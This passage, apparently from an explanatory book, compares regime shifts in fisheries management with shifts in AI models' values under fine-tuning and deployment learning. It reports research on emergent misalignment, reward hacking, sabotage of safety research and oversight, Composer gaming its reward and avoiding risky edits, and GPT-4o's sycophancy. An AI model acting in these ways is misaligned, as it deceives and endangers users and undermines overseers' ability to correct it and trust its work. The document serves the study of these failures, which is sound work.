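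The programme now faces more ordinary trouble. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024) lists a session led by Johnson and a colleague on "an emerging crisis" for the method. According to one hunting group's account, the Wisconsin Waterfowl Association's *WWA Town Hall Meeting Recap*, the federal agency is withdrawing from the process because of limited resources, leaving states to pay for their own research. In its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, Ducks Unlimited describes models that are still in use and expects another liberal season in 2027–28, although mallard numbers are down. Its experts blame drought and lost wetlands much more than hunting.

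### Trawling on the North West Shelf

Keith Sainsbury, a fisheries scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had a problem that more years of observation were unlikely to solve. Taiwanese trawlers had fished the North West Shelf, off tropical Western Australia, since 1972. Between 1962 and 1983 the total weight of fish there stayed about the same, but emperors and snappers fell from 40–60 percent of it to about 10 percent, while threadfin bream and lizardfish rose from about 10 to 25 percent. This made little difference to the trawler crews, who could sell most of these fish for similar prices in Taiwan, but a small Australian trap fleet depended on emperors and snappers.

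Sainsbury listed four explanations that fit the record. Each group of fish might have responded to fishing in its own way. Trawlers might have removed emperors and snappers that had been keeping the other fish scarce. Bream and lizardfish might be keeping emperors and snappers scarce. Or trawl nets might have torn up the large sponges and soft corals where emperors and snappers live. Seabed photographs gave some support to this last explanation, with emperors appearing in 2.1 percent of pictures that showed large sponges or similar animals and 0.3 percent of those that didn't. Sainsbury still gave all four explanations equal weight.

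The next step was to find which disagreements between the models affected the choice of plan. The best plan was to replace trawling with trap fishing, heavy under the habitat model and moderate under the other three. A manager would therefore have gained nothing by finding out which of those three was right. The analysis also assumed an even chance that the trap fishery would never grow, regardless of how the fish responded. The table gives the expected value of several plans, in millions of Australian dollars, with future income discounted by about 5 percent a year.

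| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continue trawling indefinitely | 10.0 |
| Replace trawling with moderate trap fishing at once | 35.4 |
| Continue trawling, survey for 5 years, then decide | 35.6 |
| Continue trawling, survey for 10 years, then decide | 29.7 |
| Stop all fishing for 2 years, use traps for 3, then decide | 37.4 |
| The same experiment on half the shelf, with trawling on the other half | 40.6 |
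| Know the right model from the start | 45.8 |

Five years of surveys under continued trawling added almost nothing, because sponges could not grow back while trawling went on. The experiment on half the shelf achieved about half the gain that perfect knowledge would have brought. Experiments shorter than about five years too often supported the wrong model, and those longer than about fifteen usually cost more than the extra knowledge was worth.

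State officials liked the proposal, but federal officials at first preferred to change nothing. The two governments then closed one area to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another in 1987, partly because of Sainsbury's analysis. This left three zones under different rules. Fish became more abundant in the closed areas, which attracted Australian trawlers in 1988, a response nobody had modeled. Managers had to restrict these trawlers to protect the experiment. Sainsbury conceded that adaptive management was never the formal policy, though the analysis strongly influenced what the governments did.

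A 1997 analysis found that the seabed animals and the fish associated with them had both increased somewhat, as the habitat model predicted. Twenty years later a research ship returned and sampled 100 sites. Keesing, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities*, reported that sponges were about as dense as at neighbouring sites in 1963, and denser than in the mid-1990s. Their simulations suggested that heavy trawling had removed 5 to 35 percent of the seabed animals, depending on the type, and that the populations had since recovered to within a few percent of their original levels.

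The results for fish were less clear. Emperors, snappers and other species that live among sponges increased in much of the region, but fishing had also declined overall, which would help them even if the sponges had no effect. Fish increased significantly in an area where trawling is still fairly heavy, but not in an area closed since 1998. Keesing and colleagues think the closed area never had much good habitat. Around Barrow Island, to the west, fish declined in an area that lies largely within a marine park, and nobody knows why. The experiment gave managers a good reason to protect the seabed, but it did not let them predict how each area would recover.

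### Why so few programmes reach the experiment

Walters's *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007) reports more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, most of which failed in the sense that nobody ever ran an experiment. In the handful of cases where someone did, there were serious problems with monitoring. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) found 1,336 articles in the scientific literature on adaptive management of ecosystems and biodiversity. Only 61 of these claimed to be doing it. They described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data.

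This count probably misses some real programmes, because agencies have little reason to write journal articles about routine work. Walters also required deliberate experiments, a high standard that the duck programme would not meet. But both reviews found a large gap between recommending adaptive management and carrying it out.

Walters blamed a lack of monitoring funds, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of organising such a programme. On the North West Shelf, Sainsbury expected a yearly survey to cost 0.3 million Australian dollars, more than half of the 0.5 million that foreign trawlers paid the government each year for access.

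Deliberate risk is also hard to defend. The people who lose income during an experiment may not be the ones who gain from the knowledge, and an official who causes a loss on purpose is easier to blame than one who lets a stock decline. Sainsbury acknowledged that conditions on the shelf were unusually favourable for an experiment. The existing fishery was not worth much, its boats could fish elsewhere, and the fish were short-lived enough to respond quickly.

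Countries can also use the label "experiment" to justify catching more fish. In 1998 and 1999 Japan caught more southern bluefin tuna than its agreed quota allowed, describing the extra catch as experimental fishing to reduce uncertainty about the stock. Australia and New Zealand took the dispute to an international tribunal, which ordered Japan to stop the experimental fishing unless the other two countries agreed to it or the catch counted against Japan's quota.

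Some institutions cannot easily adapt even when everyone can see that the system has changed. Summer flounder off the eastern United States have shifted north over five decades, but the states still divide the commercial quota according to where boats landed the fish in the 1980s. Harvey, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing social-ecological system complexity to promote climate-ready fisheries*, describe a growing conflict between northern and southern states over how to redivide the quota. Many northern skippers have bought permits to land their catch in the south. In Beaufort, North Carolina, boats from other states have landed more than 80 percent of the flounder since 2017. Moving quota north would therefore take work away from southern fish processors, so they too have a stake in the old formula.

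### Agreeing on the rule in advance

Fisheries managers have had more success with a simpler version of the cycle, the *harvest control rule*. This is a formula, agreed in advance, that sets the permitted catch from the latest measurements of a stock. For the imaginary stock, the rule might allow a catch of 16 percent of the surveyed stock when the survey finds at least 400,000 tonnes and no fishing below 200,000 tonnes, with the share rising in a straight line in between. A survey of 300,000 tonnes would permit 8 percent, or 24,000 tonnes. Rules built from straight segments are common in US fisheries, as Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues note in *Pretty Darn Good Control* (2023).

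The advantage of agreeing on the formula early is partly political. People argue about it before they know whose income it will reduce after the next survey, and a minister who wants a larger catch than the formula allows has to break a published rule.

*Management strategy evaluation* tests such rules in simulation before anyone uses them. The groups involved first turn their objectives into measurable quantities, such as the average catch, how much it changes from year to year, and the chance that the stock falls below a limit. Scientists build several plausible simulations of the fishery and run every candidate rule in each one. In each simulated year, the computer generates a survey of the stock, including errors, and applies the rule to the survey to set the permitted catch. The simulated fleet takes that catch, perhaps with some cheating, and the remaining fish breed. After hundreds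 of runs covering several decades, the groups compare the results and choose a rule. Developers could test rules for updating an AI model in much the same way.

The table shows a very small evaluation, without random variation. It tests three rules on three versions of the imaginary stock, each starting at 600,000 tonnes. Each cell gives the long-run yearly catch and stock size.

| Rule | r = 0.4, accurate survey | r = 0.4, survey doubles the true stock | r = 0.3, survey doubles the true stock |
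|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 90,000 tonnes | 90,000 from 658,000 | 90,000 from 658,000 | collapse |
| 16 percent of the surveyed stock | 96,000 from 600,000 | 64,000 from 200,000 | collapse |
| 16 percent, falling to zero at low stock | 96,000 from 600,000 | 64,000 from 200,000 | 44,000 from 177,000 |

No rule is best in every column. If the fish grow quickly but the survey is badly wrong, the fixed quota gives the largest catch because it ignores the survey. A boat owner who thinks slow growth is unlikely might sensibly prefer the fixed quota. A conservation group would look at the last column, where only the rule that reduces fishing at low stock sizes avoids a collapse.

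Simulation can't settle which group is right, but it can show each group what the others would lose under its preference. Groups that disagree about almost everything can often agree on a few outcomes they all want to avoid, which rules out some options and leaves less to argue about. Researchers used simulation in a similar way at Ningaloo, a coral reef in Western Australia, where they compared ways of managing recreational fishing for spangled emperor against objectives set by park managers and other stakeholders, according to WAMSI's *Management Strategies for line fishing*. Fulton, Smith and colleagues extended the approach from single species to a complex fishery in southern Australia. The method still depends on who is invited, since nobody will measure the effects on southern flounder processors, for example, if they are left out.

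The countries that had gone to court over southern bluefin tuna eventually agreed on a procedure of this kind. In 2011, when the spawning stock was roughly a twentieth of its unfished size, their commission adopted a harvest rule it had tested by simulation. The members wanted at least a 70 percent chance that the stock would reach a fifth of its unfished size by 2035, and they limited how much the quota could change at one time, which made planning easier for the fleets. The 2020 stock assessment estimated that the stock had already reached about a fifth. Earlier quota cuts and a drop in unreported catches probably also contributed to the recovery.

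### Have managed stocks improved?

The largest study of the question is *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* by Hilborn and colleagues (2020). They gathered estimates of abundance and fishing pressure for scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were increasing and had reached their managers' target levels. In regions with less developed management, fishing pressure was about three times as high and stocks were about half as abundant.

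Regions with intensive management also tend to be richer, with better enforcement and more alternative jobs for fishers, so comparing them with other regions does not isolate the effect of the rules. Many stocks grew after managers cut fishing, which is stronger evidence because it compares the same stocks before and after the change.

A more damaging criticism is that the stock estimates themselves are biased. Edgar and colleagues (2024) compared assessors' original estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years, which drew on more data. The original estimates for overfished stocks had generally been too high, and some reported recoveries were much weaker or absent. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that 85 percent more stocks had collapsed than current assessments show. The average improvement may survive this correction, since the bias differed between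 kinds of stock. But the bias is largest where managers most need accurate estimates, as it was for northern cod.

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations reviewed 2,570 fish stocks worldwide in 2025 and classified 35.5 percent as overfished. In the Northeast Pacific, where management is intensive, 92.7 percent of stocks were within sustainable limits, compared with 35.1 percent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. The drop from the previous year's global figure of 37.7 percent overfished does not show an improvement, because the earlier figure came from an older method and far fewer stocks.

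This is fairly good evidence that regular measurement followed by enforced limits on fishing works. It is much weaker evidence about whether deliberate experiments work, because most of the recovering fisheries never ran one.

### Letting a program find the rule

People usually design harvest rules by hand and compare a few of them. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. A neural network repeatedly chose the fishing pressure in a simulated fishery, and training favoured choices that led to large catches without a near-extinction. They compared its policy with two traditional rules. *Constant mortality* takes the same share of the stock every year. *Constant escapement* leaves a fixed number of fish in the water and takes everything above it, so fishing stops when the stock is below that number.

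They tested all three on four models of increasing difficulty. With a single species that had a tipping point, the network learned constant escapement, the best possible rule for that model, while constant mortality did considerably worse. With three interacting species and one fishery, all the methods did about equally well. The network outperformed the others when the fleet harvested two of the three species, and it still did when one species' growth rate drifted over time.

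Constant escapement (leaving a fixed number of fish) was the best rule for one species, but it did worse than constant mortality (catching a fixed share) in the model with two harvested species. The best rule for a simple model can therefore be a poor choice for a more complex one. In the hardest model, the fixed share that gave the highest reward also ended in a crash in a large fraction of the runs. The network avoided this by adjusting how many fish of one species to leave based on the numbers of the others.

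These results assume that the manager knows every population exactly and that the fleet does precisely what it is told, but neither is true in real fisheries. A neural network is also harder to explain to fishers than a line on a graph, and training may not have found the best policy. For now, the network is probably best used as one more candidate in a management strategy evaluation, where it would have to beat simple rules under realistic survey errors.

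### When the old state may not be worth defending

All these methods need an objective, and the usual one is to keep or restore a familiar state. A warming climate can make that impossible. Scientists at the US National Park Service and other agencies therefore developed the *resist–accept–direct* framework, which Schuurman and colleagues set out in 2020. Managers can resist a change by trying to keep the system as it was, accept the change without intervening, or direct the system towards a new state they prefer to the one it would reach by itself.

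Walleye, which are popular with anglers, have declined in many Wisconsin lakes as the water has warmed, while largemouth bass have done well. Managers can resist the decline by stocking young walleye and restricting the catch. They can also accept it and stop stocking, or direct a lake towards a good bass fishery by changing the catch limits and persuading anglers to fish for something else. The state has thousands of lakes, so managers can combine these approaches, keeping walleye in the cooler lakes where stocking is most likely to succeed.

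The framework helps people discuss a choice that agencies often make by default, but it has no rule for when to stop resisting change. Resisting for too long can produce a coerced regime that lasts only while stocking is funded. Accepting change too early may lose a population that could have recovered. Directing a system requires enough understanding to predict where it will go. Managers who are unsure can treat the choice as an experiment by stocking some lakes and leaving similar ones alone, provided someone funds fish counts in both groups.

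## Do the values of AI models shift abruptly, and do they shift back?

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, although nothing in the new training data mentioned either. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on a few hundred ordinary examples could reverse most of the change. So a model's behaviour can shift quickly and recover quickly, whereas the collapsed fish stocks did not recover quickly. It is less clear whether any of these changes is a regime shift in the ecologists' sense, because few of the experiments set out to test that.

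### What would count as a regime shift in a model?

The ecological criteria apply fairly directly to AI models: a small change in a driver produces a sharp response, two states are possible at the same level of that driver, and the state depends on history.

These criteria are easy to misapply to neural networks. A driver would be something like the share of bad examples in the training mix, but most graphs of fine-tuning plot behaviour against the number of training steps, which measures time. Suppose a developer switches a model from good data to bad data and then changes nothing else. If its behaviour collapses at step 200, we learn how fast the model moves to its new state, but not whether a slightly smaller share of bad examples would have kept it in its old one.

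The persistence test that ecologists use on lakes needs adapting too. A model's weights don't change after training stops, so any behaviour would persist. For an equivalent test, a researcher would continue training an aligned model and a misaligned one on the same data for a long time and see whether they stay different.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code did not cause it. Training on the same insecure code did not cause it on the same eight questions either, if the user had asked for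 the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. So the effect seems to depend on both the code and what the answers imply about the assistant writing them.

The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

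Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model. They found an internal pattern they called a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens one existing pattern, the broad effects of narrow data are less surprising. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the generalisation is "emergent" at all, given how the original model already represents the data.

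In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic case involving *reward hacking*, in which a model gets its reward by cheating, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the task. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply at about the same point. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread to other misbehaviour, which fits Betley's result with the classroom requests.

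Wang and colleagues also studied reward hacking on real coding tasks but did not find broad misalignment, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

### How sudden is the change?

The usual way of scoring these models can make a gradual change look abrupt. In most studies, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and their average falls steadily during training, the misalignment rate rises from zero to only 2 percent as the average falls from 90 to 50, then to 98 percent as it falls from 50 to 10. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

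Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the reported rate also depends on the questions and the judge. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. The overall rate can therefore stay flat while one kind of misbehaviour replaces another.

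Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) provided some of the best evidence for an abrupt change, because they examined the models' weights as well as their answers. They fine-tuned small open models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and as many as 40 percent of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then limited the fine-tuning to a rank-1 adapter, a minimal add-on that can push the network's internal activity in only one direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned the direction for misalignment over a narrow window of training steps in several model families and sizes.

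Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, scored a 7-billion-parameter model's malice every two training steps on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. With bad medical data, the score began to rise at steps 14 to 16. By step 20 it had reached 31 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data. The scale had no cut-off that could have created this jump. With wrong maths answers, the score stayed below 1. But these curves, like Turner's, show change over time under fixed data.

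In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) varied a driver of misalignment, the share of insecure code in training data that otherwise contained ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time at every share up to 90 percent. Training on insecure code alone causes broad misalignment, so there appears to be a threshold somewhere above 90 percent.

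The threshold largely disappeared when Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, and 25.0 percent of the time when 90 percent was. Most of the change had therefore happened at low shares of insecure code, where the standard questions couldn't detect it. The change was not smooth for every question, although the average hides this. For some questions, misalignment still appeared abruptly beyond a certain share, and for others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. But the apparent tipping point above 90 percent was due at least as much to how the model was tested as to a change in the model itself.

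### Changing back

Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their tests. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) retrained models with various degrees of misalignment to see whether any were too misaligned to recover, and all of them recovered. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misalignment also rose and then fell in GPT-4.1 models of three sizes. The exception was the smallest model trained on insecure code, which scored as more harmful after realignment than before it.

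These results count against a strong form of hysteresis, in which misalignment is a second stable state under good data. A model in that state would stay misaligned even after its developer went back to training it on good data.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, challenged the evidence on both the misalignment and the recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One training sequence used risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and the other went from safe to risky and back to safe. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions and applied the usual cut-off of 30.

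At first, the results looked like strong path dependence. Misalignment jumped during the risky phase and then dropped within 40 safe examples. When Rao and colleagues returned to the same risky answers, the model stayed aligned, as if the safe phase had protected it.

Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the risky answers could misalign the model again. According to the abstract, the rapid realignment itself also largely disappeared, but the body of the paper still describes realignment soon after the correction and puts more weight on the renewed vulnerability. In either case, the apparent immunity came mainly from a difference in length that was unrelated to financial risk.

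Rao and colleagues also looked for the internal transition that Turner reported. The direction of the adapter's updates spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases. The updates kept oscillating whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They concluded that emergent misalignment exists but is more brittle than earlier work suggested. This criticism is fair, but their evidence comes mostly from one model and one dataset, scored with the same coarse cut-off they warn about.

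Recovery can also be incomplete in a way that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. The extra training clearly helped, and the model then looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. With the Python-string instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, which is a low rate but about ten times the rate without the instruction.

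### Does the route matter?

Rao's first result shows how easily a flaw in the data can be mistaken for dependence on history. Two other studies tested for such dependence more directly.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, used Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ] )

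Here y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Pollanen treats β as the driver and a larger β as stronger pressure. This is debatable, because in the usual derivation of the method a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which would mean a gentler change.

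The main experiment trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1, using a fresh copy of the model for each value. Only Mistral-7B changed sharply. Its logic score, which is positive when the model assigns higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, was positive only at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. LLaMA-2-7B failed the logic questions at every β value, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly.

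Even for Mistral, the evidence of a sharp change is weak. The score is based on only three logic questions. It never rose above +0.16 in the positive band, and it was −0.06 at β = 0.009, in the middle of the band. Scores from repeated runs at a nearby β had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so some of these scores could easily have had the opposite sign. Pollanen acknowledges that the edges of the band move from run to run.

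The test of path dependence used five pairs of runs that ended at the same setting. One run in each pair trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at 0.02 for 200 steps, then at 0.01 for another 200.

| Measure | Direct path | After β = 0.02 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following formats | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims (sycophancy) | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

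The detour made every measure worse on average, and the direction was consistent across the five pairs. But it also doubled the amount of training, which might explain the damage by itself, and Pollanen doesn't report a run with 400 steps at 0.01. A longer final phase might also have shrunk the difference, since a slow recovery looks like hysteresis if training stops too soon. Logic and formatting are capabilities rather than values. The result for resistance to false claims, the measure closest to a value, was not statistically significant.

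Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found stronger evidence that models keep traces of their history. They trained models towards one kind of behaviour, then away from it, then towards it again. They started the last stage from a checkpoint at which the model's score had returned to its original level. Models that had spent longer in the first stage still relearned the behaviour faster.

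This happened with safe answers, positive or negative film reviews, and emergent misalignment. A model that had been misaligned and then repaired became misaligned again after only a few steps of bad training. Once Rao and colleagues had matched the answer lengths, they similarly found that repair gave no lasting protection.

The trace shows in the probabilities a model gives to the safe answers it was trained on. In one run with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of those answers was −1.38 before any safety training. After 128 steps of safety training and a return to the original safety score, it was −1.15. After 1,024 steps and the same return, it was −1.04. The models had similar safety scores but weren't in the same state. Similarly, a lake's water can clear while its sediment still holds phosphorus built up over decades.

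The pattern for misalignment was noisier, and in one of the three runs the longest training left a weaker trace than the shortest. The last stage also used the same kind of data as the first, so some of the speed-up may come from memorized answers rather than a lasting disposition. Even so, the matched starting scores make this better evidence of path dependence than Pollanen's comparison.

### A pull towards earlier training

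A model that changes back so easily may be returning to its pretrained behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to do this, and they call the tendency *elasticity*. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Their decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour.

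The proposed explanation is that alignment data is tiny compared with pretraining data. In a simplified mathematical model, Ji and colleagues show that new training disturbs what a network learned from a small dataset far more than what it learned from a large one. The rebound grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If this holds for much larger models, it supports Steinhardt's warning that developers should not expect fine-tuning to repair bad goals from pretraining. However, the unsafe examples used in these experiments push a model away from safety, so the results don't show that a model would drift back on its own.

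Huang and colleagues offer a more precise account of the rebound. In the simplest case, where the answer is one word and training on one question does not affect others, the share S of aligned answers changes at each step by

ΔS = η · S · (1 − S) · [ D + (1 − S) · n₋ − S · n₊ ]

η is the learning rate and D is the push from the training data. The terms n₊ and n₋ measure how narrow the model's aligned and misaligned answers are. Each is 1 if the model always gives the same answer of that kind, and close to 0 if its answers vary widely.

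If the new data has nothing to do with safety, D is zero, and if the two narrowness terms also stay fixed, S settles at n₋/(n₊ + n₋). When all the aligned answers are one stock refusal, n₊ is 1, so with n₋ at 0.1 only 9 percent of answers end up aligned. If the aligned answers are as varied as the misaligned ones, 50 percent end up aligned.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training models to refuse harmful requests, either with one fixed sentence or in ten different styles. The models trained on the fixed sentence lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training consisted of ordinary instructions. Training on ordinary instructions is closer to drift than training on unsafe examples, as in Ji's experiments. The result also suggests that training on varied examples of good behaviour could be a practical remedy.

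The bracket in the equation falls in a straight line as S rises, so with D and the narrowness terms n₊ and n₋ fixed, there is at most one resting point between 0 and 1, and it is stable. This is balancing feedback, so the rebound alone doesn't produce the fold associated with regime shifts. A second stable state would have to come from changes in D, n₊ and n₋ during training, which Huang and colleagues do not rule out.

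Other evidence seems to show the opposite problem, that earlier training is too hard to override. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small open models decide whether to allow or remove medical claims and social-media posts. They then gave each model a written policy that was more permissive or more restrictive than its original decisions. Between 20 and 49 percent of the relevant decisions stayed the same under the permissive policy, and as many as 89.8 percent did under the restrictive one. Fine-tuning the models on the new policy made them less responsive in six of eight cases, though three of the eight training sets ran short of examples.

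These figures probably overstate the resistance. Barreto and colleagues meant to count only decisions that conflicted with the new policy, but for each model and subject, the shares of decisions counted as conflicting with the permissive and restrictive policies add up to exactly 100 percent. They seem to have counted everything a model originally allowed as a conflict with the restrictive policy, including material the policy also allows.

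In one fine-tuned model, most of the apparent resistance to stricter moderation came from posts that were neither hateful nor offensive. Under the stricter policy, the model still allowed about 95 percent of these posts, which looks correct, and removed more than three quarters of the hateful and offensive posts it had previously allowed. Some real resistance may remain in the data, but a model that doesn't follow a written policy might just be bad at applying it.

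### Which criteria have models met?

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour abruptly over time. Coarse scoring is unlikely to explain all of this, because abrupt changes also appear in Park's continuous scores. There is much less evidence that a small change in a driver can cause a sharp change in behaviour. Dubiński's apparent threshold mostly disappeared with a better-chosen prompt, and Pollanen, using a test of logic, found a sharp change in only one of three model families.

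There is reasonable evidence for a weaker form of path dependence, in which a model's past affects how quickly it changes later. None of these studies shows two values-related states that both persist under the same continuing training. For now, the misaligned models seem to show a steep but mostly reversible response to training, with some hidden effect of earlier training remaining.

A researcher could test this by extending Dubiński's experiment. They would train the same model throughout, rather than a fresh copy for each mixture, raising the share of insecure code from 0 to 100 percent in small steps and then lowering it again. At each step, they would train until the model's behaviour stopped changing. The model would show hysteresis if it were aligned at 50 percent on the way up but misaligned at 50 percent on the way down, and stayed misaligned with further training on that mixture.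 The answers would need to match in length, and the tests to include prompts that resemble the bad data.

Reinforcement learning may be a better place to look than training on fixed examples, because the model learns from its own outputs and can amplify its existing habits. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this. When they rewarded models for bad advice, those without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it, but earlier safety training made little difference when they fine-tuned models on written examples of bad advice.

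## What happens to a model's values when it keeps learning after release?

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers tested models that had stopped changing. Most AI models in late 2026 still don't change while people use them, but the systems built around them increasingly do. In experiments, agents that learn from their own experience usually become less safe, even when all of it is harmless. Most of this change looks gradual, but the clearest tipping point appears in a group of agents, where each agent's best choice depends on what the others do.

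### What keeps changing after release

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so a user's praise for an answer doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. The weights change only when the developer releases a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT.

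Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, changes much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. Each checkpoint is frozen while people use it, so Composer doesn't learn during a conversation, but users' reactions can affect its weights the same day.

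Many other systems learn without any change to the weights. An *agent* is a program in which a model uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks. Some agents save notes on past tasks, rewrite their own standing instructions or build tools for later use. The model reads this material before its next task, so its behaviour can change a good deal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that where the learning is stored matters for safety, because a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

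A model that rewrites its own weights during use is still a research project. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) comments on a November paper in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues damaged a model and had it repair the fault itself.

### Forgetting safety training, and losing the ability to learn

A network has no separate set of weights for safety, so training it on new material can weaken its refusals even if the material is harmless, as Huang and colleagues found when training on ordinary instructions.

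Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, followed this process in models that set themselves coding problems and trained on solving them. They trained the models for 200 steps and tested them on a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, which is slow drift. Some were base models, which don't go through the usual safety training, so forgetting it can't explain their decline. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through such training also became less safe after learning from planning tasks it had generated.

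Some harmless training examples seem to damage a model's safety more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a safe model as sitting in a basin, much like Holling's domains of attraction. Training only on examples that produced moderate gradients left this basin about as wide as in the original model.

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new. In *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported that networks trained on long sequences of image-recognition tasks became worse at learning each new task, until they did no better than a shallow network. Resetting a small share of little-used units during training prevented the decline. This slow drift affects an ability rather than values, but it matters for steering because a model that can no longer learn is also hard to correct. *Beyond Static Models*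 (2026) points out that laws, norms and known faults all change, so developers will need to make corrections.

Cursor's results show no sign of this problem so far. In a comparison on live users, real-time training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28 percent more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 percent. But the comparison covered one product over a fairly short period, and Dohare's networks also learned well at first.

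### Learning from what users reward

A model that trains on users' reactions learns whatever earns good reactions, including things the developer didn't intend. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate began to fall, but Cursor noticed and changed the reward, which stopped the decline early. Jackson and colleagues say the rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

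OpenAI had less warning with GPT-4o. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive eagerness to please. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

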